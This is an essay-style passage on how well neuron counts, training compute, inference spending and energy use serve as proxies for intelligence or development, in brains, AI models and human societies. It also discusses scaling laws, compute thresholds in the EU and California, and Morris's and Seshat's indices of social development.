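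Total neuron counts are also not directly comparable between birds and mammals, because their neurons are distributed differently across brain regions. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that mammals have 0.26 neurons in the pallium for each neuron in the cerebellum, while parrots have 1.6.

Even in the right brain region, the number of neurons is a limited guide to intelligence. Birds lack pyramidal neurons, whose long fibres link distant parts of a mammal's cortex, and *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that birds might need more neurons than mammals to do the same computations. Results from ravens suggest the opposite. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, less than a quarter of the orangutan's estimated 5.5 billion, yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive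 skills* found that ravens and great apes performed comparably on its tests.

### Brain size and test scores

Brain size varies up to twofold among normal adults, so researchers can also test the proxy within our own species. Larger brains generally have more neurons and use more energy. In 2015 Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The UK Biobank test lasts only two minutes, which makes its scores noisy, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher.

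Squaring the correlation between brain size and test scores gives the share of variation in scores that is associated with brain size, which is about 6% for Pietschnig and colleagues and 4% for Nave and colleagues. Someone whose brain is larger than those of five people in six would be expected to score 3 or 4 IQ points above average. The link is real but far too weak to rank individuals by. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, but the average scores of men and women hardly differ.

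### The same brains with more knowledge

Human brains have been about their present size for at least 200,000 years, and each still runs on about 20 watts. In that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. The main reason is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. Calculus took mathematicians many centuries to develop, and a student can now learn it in a few months.

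One reply is that total brain computation has grown with the population. About 5 million people were alive when farming began, and their brains together used about 100 megawatts. Today's 8.1 billion brains use about 160 gawatts, which is about 1,600 times as much and nearly three times the electricity that the world's data centres use.

Some historical evidence supports this reply. The economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most populous region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. More people can produce more ideas, and they can specialise.

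But population explains only part of the growth. Since 1950 the world's population has grown a little over threefold, while its economy has grown 14-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 45% of that increase. The rest is output per person, which more than quadrupled with no change in the brain. Output is an imperfect measure of knowledge, and machines and fuel also contributed to it, but people had to learn how to build those machines.

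Knowledge also accumulates, whereas power and operations per second are rates. If every book and computer file disappeared overnight and untrained people replaced every trained expert, humanity's total brain computation would be the same, but humanity could do far less.

### Why organisation matters

The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is the best available resource measure for comparing brains. It ranks mammals more sensibly than the brain's total power use or total number of neurons, and it helps explain the abilities of small-brained birds. It probably works because related species have similar neurons connected in similar ways, so more neurons mean more of the same kind of processing. This reliance on similarity makes the measure hard to extend to machines, or to minds with a different design.

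How a brain distributes its energy may matter more than the total it uses. *The human brain's energy puzzle* (Dolan, 2023) describes research showing that areas involved in memory and reasoning use significantly more energy than others, which challenges the idea that brain size alone explains human cognition.

The clearest evidence that resources are not enough comes from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Even with the most computationally demanding neuron model in Carlsmith's table, simulating all of them would take about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second, under a thousandth of the advertised peak of one Nvidia B200 chip. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, because researchers did not know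 enough about how its neurons work together.

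## How well computation predicts what AI systems can do

AI models allow a more controlled test than brains do of how well computation predicts ability, because a developer can train the same design at several sizes, record how much computation each took and compare the results. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. Researchers usually count both in floating-point operations (FLOP).

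For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls along a power law as model size, data or compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

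L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05 for compute. At that value, using ten times the compute reduces the loss above L∞ by only about 11%.

Each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 above the floor. Lowering that excess to 0.9 takes 8 times the compute. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 multiplies the compute by about 11, and going from 0.6 to 0.5 multiplies it by 38. Going from 1.0 to 0.5 takes about a million times the original compute.

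In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split compute into its two ingredients:

L = F + a × N^(−p) + b × D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, F is the floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. A developer who enlarges the model without adding data shrinks only the middle term. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, although both were trained with about the same amount of compute.

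These laws summarise experiments over a limited range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating them as universal theorems. They also forecast how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as what it can do.

### Compute and test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link to capability directly. They compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Their equation is

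ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer, y / (1 − y), by 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, the next tenfold increase would raise it to 83%, and a third would raise it to 91%.

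Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, while peculiarities of individual models explained 47%. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier, among the most capable models of their time. Between Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. According to the equation, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by slightly more than that. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute.

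The two results are consistent because a 5,000-fold difference in compute outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency, but most pairs of models in the sample are much closer in compute. Training compute is therefore a good guide to what two systems can do when they differ in it by a factor of thousands, but a poor one when they differ by a factor of ten.

One weakness of the frontier result is that it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, because OpenAI has not published the figure. That estimate looks high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5, the next model in the series, would have needed only 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue OpenAI's trend. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any estimates from the source of the GPT-4.5 figure, and compute remained the largest contributor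 to frontier gains.

A larger gap is that the study excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, and every model that advanced the frontier on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The best evidence that compute predicts capability therefore comes from a kind of model that no longer led by the end of the sample. Adding ten reasoning models to the data lowered the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, though compute remained the largest factor.

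### Effective compute

Much of what looks like the effect of compute may come from better methods, because developers improved their methods during the same years in which they enlarged their training runs. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given capability. Researchers combine it with compute in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

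If a new method reaches the same test score as an old one with a third of the FLOP, a training run that uses the new method has three times the effective compute of a run that uses the old method and the same number of FLOP.

Suppose that for three years physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold a year. Physical compute rises by a factor of 5³ = 125 and efficiency by a factor of 3³ = 27, so effective compute, the product of the two, rises by a factor of 125 × 27 = 3,375. Counting only FLOP would miss the factor of 27. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the 5-fold rate for the largest training runs.

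*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the 3-fold rate by fitting a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason.

Ho and colleagues arrived at a central estimate of 6-fold a year for frontier models. They assumed that

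capability = k × ln(compute) + b

and measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models, on the grounds that models in one family share the same methods and data. Any rise in b over the years then reflects better methods. They found k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6. The result is fragile because k differed between the families, and the estimates ranged from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

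The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of these estimates. For each level of capability, the post fits a line over time through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year in the median of these lines and 60-fold in an average with subjective weights. The data run from 2023 to 2025 and include post-training. They describe catch-up, in which developers reproduce a known capability with less compute, rather than advances at the frontier.

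The choice among these rates changes how much of the story physical compute tells. The table applies each rate for three years, with physical compute growing 5-fold a year throughout. The last column gives physical compute's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale:

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain over three years | Growth in effective compute | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
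| 3-fold | 27 | 3,375 | 59% |
| 6-fold | 216 | 27,000 | 47% |
| 16-fold | 4,096 | 512,000 | 37% |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 27 million | 28% |

The last two rows probably overstate growth at the frontier, because they apply a catch-up rate to it. They are also the most sensitive to noise. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts gains of 16- to 26-fold as a fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but considers them too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

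Some of the measured gains in efficiency come from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of efficiency usually include only the small model's compute, so the benefit of the teacher's compute appears to come from a better method.

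The Epoch AI article nevertheless gives a best guess that efficiency has improved 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. One comparison avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Compared with the trend for earlier GPT models, that result implies that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year.

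### Gains that appear only at scale

Effective compute multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency of the method, which assumes that a better method helps a small training run by the same factor as a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training older and newer designs at several sizes. Epoch AI reports that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the results imply that modern methods are more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM. Most of that gain comes from the move to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data.

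*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show what follows if efficiency depends on scale. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose instead that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. Better algorithms in this model are useless until someone has enough compute to exploit them.

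If real progress is at all like this, physical compute is a better proxy for frontier capability than the table suggests, because some of the gain credited to efficiency depends on larger training runs. It is also harder to say how fast methods are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline a researcher picks, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They add that a valuable method may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow its discovery as well as its use.

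The evidence for this is still thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the finding conclusive, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and applying the finding at 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for similar changes in scaling-law exponents and found them negligible. Scale also cannot easily explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Epoch AI attributes that improvement mainly to better data.

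### Models that break the ranking

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a more capable model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not confirmed either model's training compute. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their central value of k implies that closing that gap with unchanged methods would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute.

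The reason was that extra compute had become more useful in post-training than in pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what had taken $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, data and experiments than competition allowed.

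GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, took less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale and o3 scores 2.51. Reaching o3's score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 225 times GPT-4's compute. This figure depends heavily on k, ranging from about 95 with the highest value from the Llama families to about 2,000 with the lowest, but even 95 is far more than three.

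Defenders of compute as a proxy can reply that these comparisons count only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Ranking models by compute may therefore still work if the count includes everything a company uses for development. But outsiders can rarely measure that total or assign it to a particular model.

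The ranking also depends on the task. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 the higher overall score.

Small models also catch up with large ones quickly. According to Epoch AI, any frontier capability is likely to be widely available in less than a year in open models that people can download and run on a personal computer. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to train a model that scores 15% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell 50-fold over the period they sampled. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

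A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The training compute was the same both times, yet the 37-point difference is larger than the 33 points that the MMLU-Pro equation gives for a hundredfold increase in training compute from a starting score of 50%.

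### Compute spent on answers

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer or make more attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the cost of this in unusual detail. The benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

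Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Every other attempt ran out of budget without producing a verified proof.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and the extra inference compute allowed it to solve three further problems. Its solutions to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, so it would have failed on the original budget even if it had taken the same route.

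The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem solved. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional problems cost about $67,000 each. Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions, a diminishing return like those the scaling laws show for training.

The budgets, setup and number of attempts varied between these runs, so they were not a controlled test of compute. Epoch AI does not count the three extra solutions towards Astra's score. Luck also played a part, since Astra solved two of those three problems in only one of three attempts each. It solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts, but the cost per attempt ranged from $47 to $271, a nearly sixfold difference for the same model and the same result.

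The additional spending produced no solution for 63 of the problems, but other people and systems solved some of these within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been settled by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Astra's failure to solve a problem on Epoch AI's budget was therefore a poor guide to whether others could solve it.

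The four models that solved nothing had the same budget as Astra, $300 per problem. Extra inference compute builds on what a model can already do, so a model with almost no chance of solving a problem gains little from it. Dollars are also only a rough measure of the number of operations, because companies charge different prices for the same amount of computing.

### From computation to energy

Moving from operations to energy adds the efficiency of the hardware to that of the model. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured both at once by dividing the share of questions a model answers correctly by the average power its chip draws. They tested more than 20 small models, of the kind that can run on a powerful personal computer, on about a million single questions and requests. The best combination of model and chip in each year was:

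| Year | Model and chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Implied power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models raised accuracy by a factor of 3.1, and better hardware cut power use by a factor of 1.7 (see table).

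Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. A chip that draws 100 watts for ten minutes scores the same as one that draws 100 watts for a second, if their answers are equally accurate. Accuracy per joule corrects this. By that measure, efficiency rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. Hardware therefore contributed more than models, whereas models contributed more when efficiency was measured per watt.

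Both ratios measure efficiency, not intelligence. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so better answers could raise the 2025 figure by a factor of only 1.4, and any further gain would have to come from lower power. The ratio also favours weak systems. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly on 10 watts scores seven times as high as the 2025 leader. Small models can also handle most of the questions used. On harder problems, such as those posed by Erdős, a model that solves none scores zero however little power it uses.

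Energy per answer also depends on how people organise the work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a cloud chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handled 64 requests together as when it handled them one at a time. In a simulation, they sent each request to a small model if it seemed easy enough and to a large one otherwise. Even when the sorting was right only 80% of the time, this used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model, with no loss of quality. Two companies could therefore provide the same service with the same models but use very different amounts of energy.

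A theoretical approach turns the ratio upside down. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines

Φ = P / I

where P is the power a system uses and I is its intelligence, measured as a weighted sum of its scores on a fixed list of tasks. Perrier derives a minimum for Φ in three steps:

1. A system that performs N irreversible bit operations in a time τ must use at least N × kT ln 2 of energy, by the Landauer limit. Real hardware uses F times as much.
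2. Its intelligence is at most α × N, where α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield.
3. Dividing the power by the intelligence cancels N and leaves Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ).

The formula treats wasteful hardware, F, and unproductive algorithms, α, separately, so a civilisation can get more intelligence from a watt by improving either. But the second step ties intelligence to a count of operations from the start, which assumes much of what must be shown before computation can serve as a proxy for intelligence. Perrier justifies this step by arguing that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding all but one, which destroys information. But a reversible computer of the kind Bennett described could plan while erasing very little, so planning may require very few irreversible operations.

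Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversibility holds. The paper also doesn't measure α for any system, so its formula can't yet be used to calculate a number of watts. A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), separates the hardware that adapts or trains a system from the hardware that runs it. This distinction matters for any energy figure because the energy of one training run is spread over every later use of the model. A model that answers a billion questions uses much less total energy per answer than one its developer abandons after a month.

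### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers can rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or apply the same duties to a model below it.

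California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and sets its computation threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers the post-training that GPT-5 relied on. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state agency must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

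Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and electricity. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on how well the testers draw out what a model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a threshold should trigger closer examination, but that regulators should not use compute alone to decide which precautions a model needs. The results of Mertens and colleagues support this limited use, since very large differences in compute separate frontier models from the rest.

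Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that add little to its FLOP count. She doubts that anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use compute thresholds, she recommends that they adjust the thresholds as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

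A fixed computation threshold can quickly go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^25 after about two years. The same reduction would take 15 months at 6-fold a year, and between 7 and 10 months at MIRI's catch-up rates. Models with the same abilities as an earlier one that exceeded California's threshold could then fall below it, and soon after below Europe's.

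As physical compute grows, a fixed regulatory threshold covers more models. At 5-fold a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold every 17 months, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models comes to include ordinary ones. If regulators raised it to keep pace with the largest runs, they would let through more of the efficient models below it, but if they left it in place, they would have to examine a growing number of models that were no longer near the frontier.

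Neither threshold counts inference compute. GPT-6 Astra failed on a $300 budget and solved a problem for $1,384, but its training compute was the same in both cases, so a rule based on training compute treats them alike. A threshold that included inference compute would be harder to apply, because a developer doesn't know before release how much computing each user will buy.

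## Energy use and the development of human societies

In 1943 the American anthropologist Leslie White argued in *Energy and the Evolution of Culture* that culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools use that energy more efficiently. He later shortened this law to E × T → C, where E is energy per person, T is the efficiency of the technology that uses it, and C is the resulting level of culture.

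White's law included efficiency from the start, so it doesn't support the idea that energy use alone measures progress. If the people of a village replace their open fires with stoves and cook twice as much with the same wood, they have advanced by White's law without using any more energy. The law has the same form as the throughput equation, in which computation depends on both power and energy per operation.

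The law's weak point is T, the efficiency term. White had no independent way to measure the efficiency of a whole culture, so a defender could explain any society that advanced without using more energy per person by saying that its efficiency must have risen. Evidence can contradict only the part of the law that concerns energy per person.

White also differs from Kardashev in measuring energy per person rather than a civilisation's total. India uses several times as much energy as Germany but far less per person. A growing population raises the total even if nobody's life changes, so energy per person is the better guide to how people live.

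### Morris's index

White had a law but few figures to test it with. Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford University, has since estimated energy use for the past 16,000 years. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, wanted to establish when the West had been ahead of the East. For that he needed a number for social development, which he defines as a group's "ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". The index, which Morris presented again in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), has four traits:

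- energy capture, meaning all the energy that each person takes from nature as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials
- organisation, for which he uses the population of the largest city
- war-making capacity, judged from the size of armies, their weapons and their effectiveness
- information technology, judged from literacy and the means of storing and sending information.

The society that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other society gets points in proportion. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so the West scored 250 for energy. The Japanese captured 104,000, so the East scored 113.

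Morris compares only the most developed region on each side at each date, which he calls the core. The Western core moved from south-west Asia to the Mediterranean, then to north-west Europe and finally to the United States. His energy figures for it include the following (1,000 kilocalories a day is about 48 watts):

| Date | Western core | Kilocalories per person per day | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
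| 14,000 BCE | Foragers in south-west Asia | 4,000 | 190 |
| 5000 BCE | Early farmers in south-west Asia | 8,000 | 390 |
| 3000 BCE | Egypt | 12,000 | 580 |
| 100 CE | Central Mediterranean under Rome | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 700 CE | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 1700 CE | France, Britain and the Netherlands | 32,000 | 1,550 |
| 1800 CE | France and Britain | 38,000 | 1,800 |
| 1900 CE | Germany, France, Britain and the United States | 92,000 | 4,500 |
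| 2000 CE | United States | 230,000 | 11,100 |

Nearly all the growth in energy use came from things other than food. A person who eats much more than 3,000 kilocalories a day for long becomes ill, and even a diet rich in meat takes only about 10,000, including the animals' feed. Agrarian societies reached a limit of just over 30,000 kilocalories per person a day, first under Rome and again in China around 1100. They exceeded it only after British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. Morris estimates that fossil fuels supplied 7,000 kilocalories per person a day in 1800 and 41,000 in 1900.

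### Energy as a test of an index that contains it

Morris asked whether energy capture alone would work as well as all four traits, since cities, armies and books are all ways of using energy. Its graph looked much like that of the full index. In both, the West led for 90% of the period and the East was ahead between about 550 and 1750.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because energy makes up most of the index, so comparing the two is largely comparing energy with itself. In *Developing Scales of Development*, a 2014 review of the book, the anthropologist Thomas Currie found that energy generally contributes 75% or more of the total score, even though the four traits nominally have equal weight. This happens because Morris scores each trait against its level in 2000. War-making capacity rose fifty-fold during the twentieth century, so the Western core had only about 5 points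 for it in 1900, when it already had 100 for energy. Rome, with about a million people, scored fewer than 10 points for city size but 34 for energy.

Some of the energy figures are circular in another way. Economists' estimates of Roman output per person, converted into energy, range from about 4,400 kilocalories a day across the empire to 12,700 in Italy. Estimates based on wages in Rome and Pompeii range from 12,000 to 43,000. Morris settled on 31,000. He argued that the output estimates allow at most 75% as much energy for everything else people used as for their food, when firewood and building materials alone would take far more. To estimate the difference, he looked at the size of houses, the quantity of pottery and the number of shipwrecks. He also reasoned that energy capture in classical Greece must have been unusually high because so many people lived in towns. These inferences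 are sensible, but they estimate energy partly from signs of development, so a correlation between the two proves little.

Currie partly checked Morris's results by using only the populations of the largest cities, which he considers the most objective of the four traits, and found much the same pattern of East and West overtaking one another. He also notes that Morris gets the same basic pattern by taking logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduces the weight of energy. Both checks support Morris's history of which region was ahead, but they don't show that development rises in proportion to energy.

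By Morris's own account, energy capture alone is not an adequate measure of social development in the twentieth century. Between 1900 and 2000, energy capture in the Western core rose 2.5-fold, while the largest city grew fourfold, war-making capacity fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold. The last two figures depend on how he scored things like nuclear weapons and computer networks, but no plausible scoring would reduce either increase to 2.5-fold.

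### Measuring complexity without energy

A fairer test needs a measure of development that excludes energy. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues built one from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence about polities. *Rise of the war machines* defines a polity as an independent political unit of any size, from a self-governing village to an empire.

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and reanalyses the data. Turchin's sample covered 285 polities in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised. His team combined 51 variables into nine measures. Four concern size: the polity's population, its territory, the population of its capital and the number of levels in its hierarchies. The other five are government, infrastructure, writing, the kinds of texts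 people wrote, and money. The measures therefore include information systems but not energy.

The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation between polities. This sum captured 77% of the variation, and the next best captured 6%. All nine measures contributed about equally to the first sum. Polities with large capitals, for example, also tended to have officials, roads, written texts and coins. This is good evidence that "level of development" describes something real about pre-industrial societies, since a historian who knows a polity's score on some of the measures can make a fair guess at the rest.

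However, part of the 77% comes from the choice of measures. Shin and colleagues point out that Turchin's team picked quantities that one would expect to increase together. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat, so independent replications are also scarce.

*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), a later paper by Turchin and colleagues, tested 17 possible causes of societies' rise on this scale. It found the best support for a combination of more productive farming and new military technology, above all cavalry and iron weapons. Farming supplied most of the energy in these societies, so the result is non-circular evidence that energy played a role. But a more productive hectare can feed more people without giving each of them more energy, so the result fits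 a measure based on total energy at least as well as it fits White's measure of energy per person.

### Thresholds of size and information

Shin and colleagues looked for patterns that a single score would hide, and found that polities typically go through three phases. At first they grow mainly in population and territory. After they pass a point named the Scale Threshold, their writing, texts and money develop faster than their size. After a second point, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BCE and near the second around 2100 BCE. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second in the fifth century CE, and within a hundred years it had a palace, a national treasury and a law code.

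Shin and colleagues suggest that a large polity without good records stops growing, or even collapses, because it cannot coordinate its people. If so, two societies that use the same energy per person could have different prospects if only one of them had writing. The databank contains no small societies with sophisticated information systems, which suggests that people develop such systems only when a society is large enough for them to be useful.

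Energy may still help to explain which societies reached the thresholds. Few of the American societies in the sample passed even the first, and only the Inca passed the second. Shin and colleagues favour the explanation that the Americas generally lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads, which made it hard to move goods and armies. The Inca had llamas for cargo and developed the *quipu*, a system of records made from knotted cords. Pack animals are a source of power, but they mattered here because they could provide transport, which firewood could not.

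The thresholds are tentative. Shin and colleagues identified them mainly by inspecting graphs, their sample omits the Maya and the Aztecs, and they describe the boundaries as "elastic and porous". Researchers also disagree about whether one scale is enough. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) analysed 271 past societies from an improved version of the databank and found two broad types, containing five narrower groups. Shin and colleagues also saw two clusters but concluded that they were probably a statistical artefact, caused partly by regional records that begin at different stages of development.

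### Energy and income today

Seshat's data stop before industrialisation, so evidence about high energy use has to come from modern countries. The ecologist James Brown and colleagues compared some 220 of them in *Energetic Limits to Economic Growth* (2011) and found that

energy use per person ∝ (GDP per person)^0.76

Energy use rises with GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year) raised to the power of 0.76. A country ten times as rich therefore uses about six times as much energy, or about 40% less for each dollar of output. If the exponent were 1, it would use ten times as much. Brown and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that economic growth requires more energy.

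World energy use per person has grown more slowly than comparisons between countries at a single date would predict. Over the 75 years of the Energy Institute's record, world output per person rose just over fourfold. According to Brown's formula, energy use per person should have tripled, but it less than doubled. Energy use per unit of GDP fell by 57%, or about 1.1% a year. Income and energy use are related fairly well at any one date, but the energy used at a given income keeps falling.

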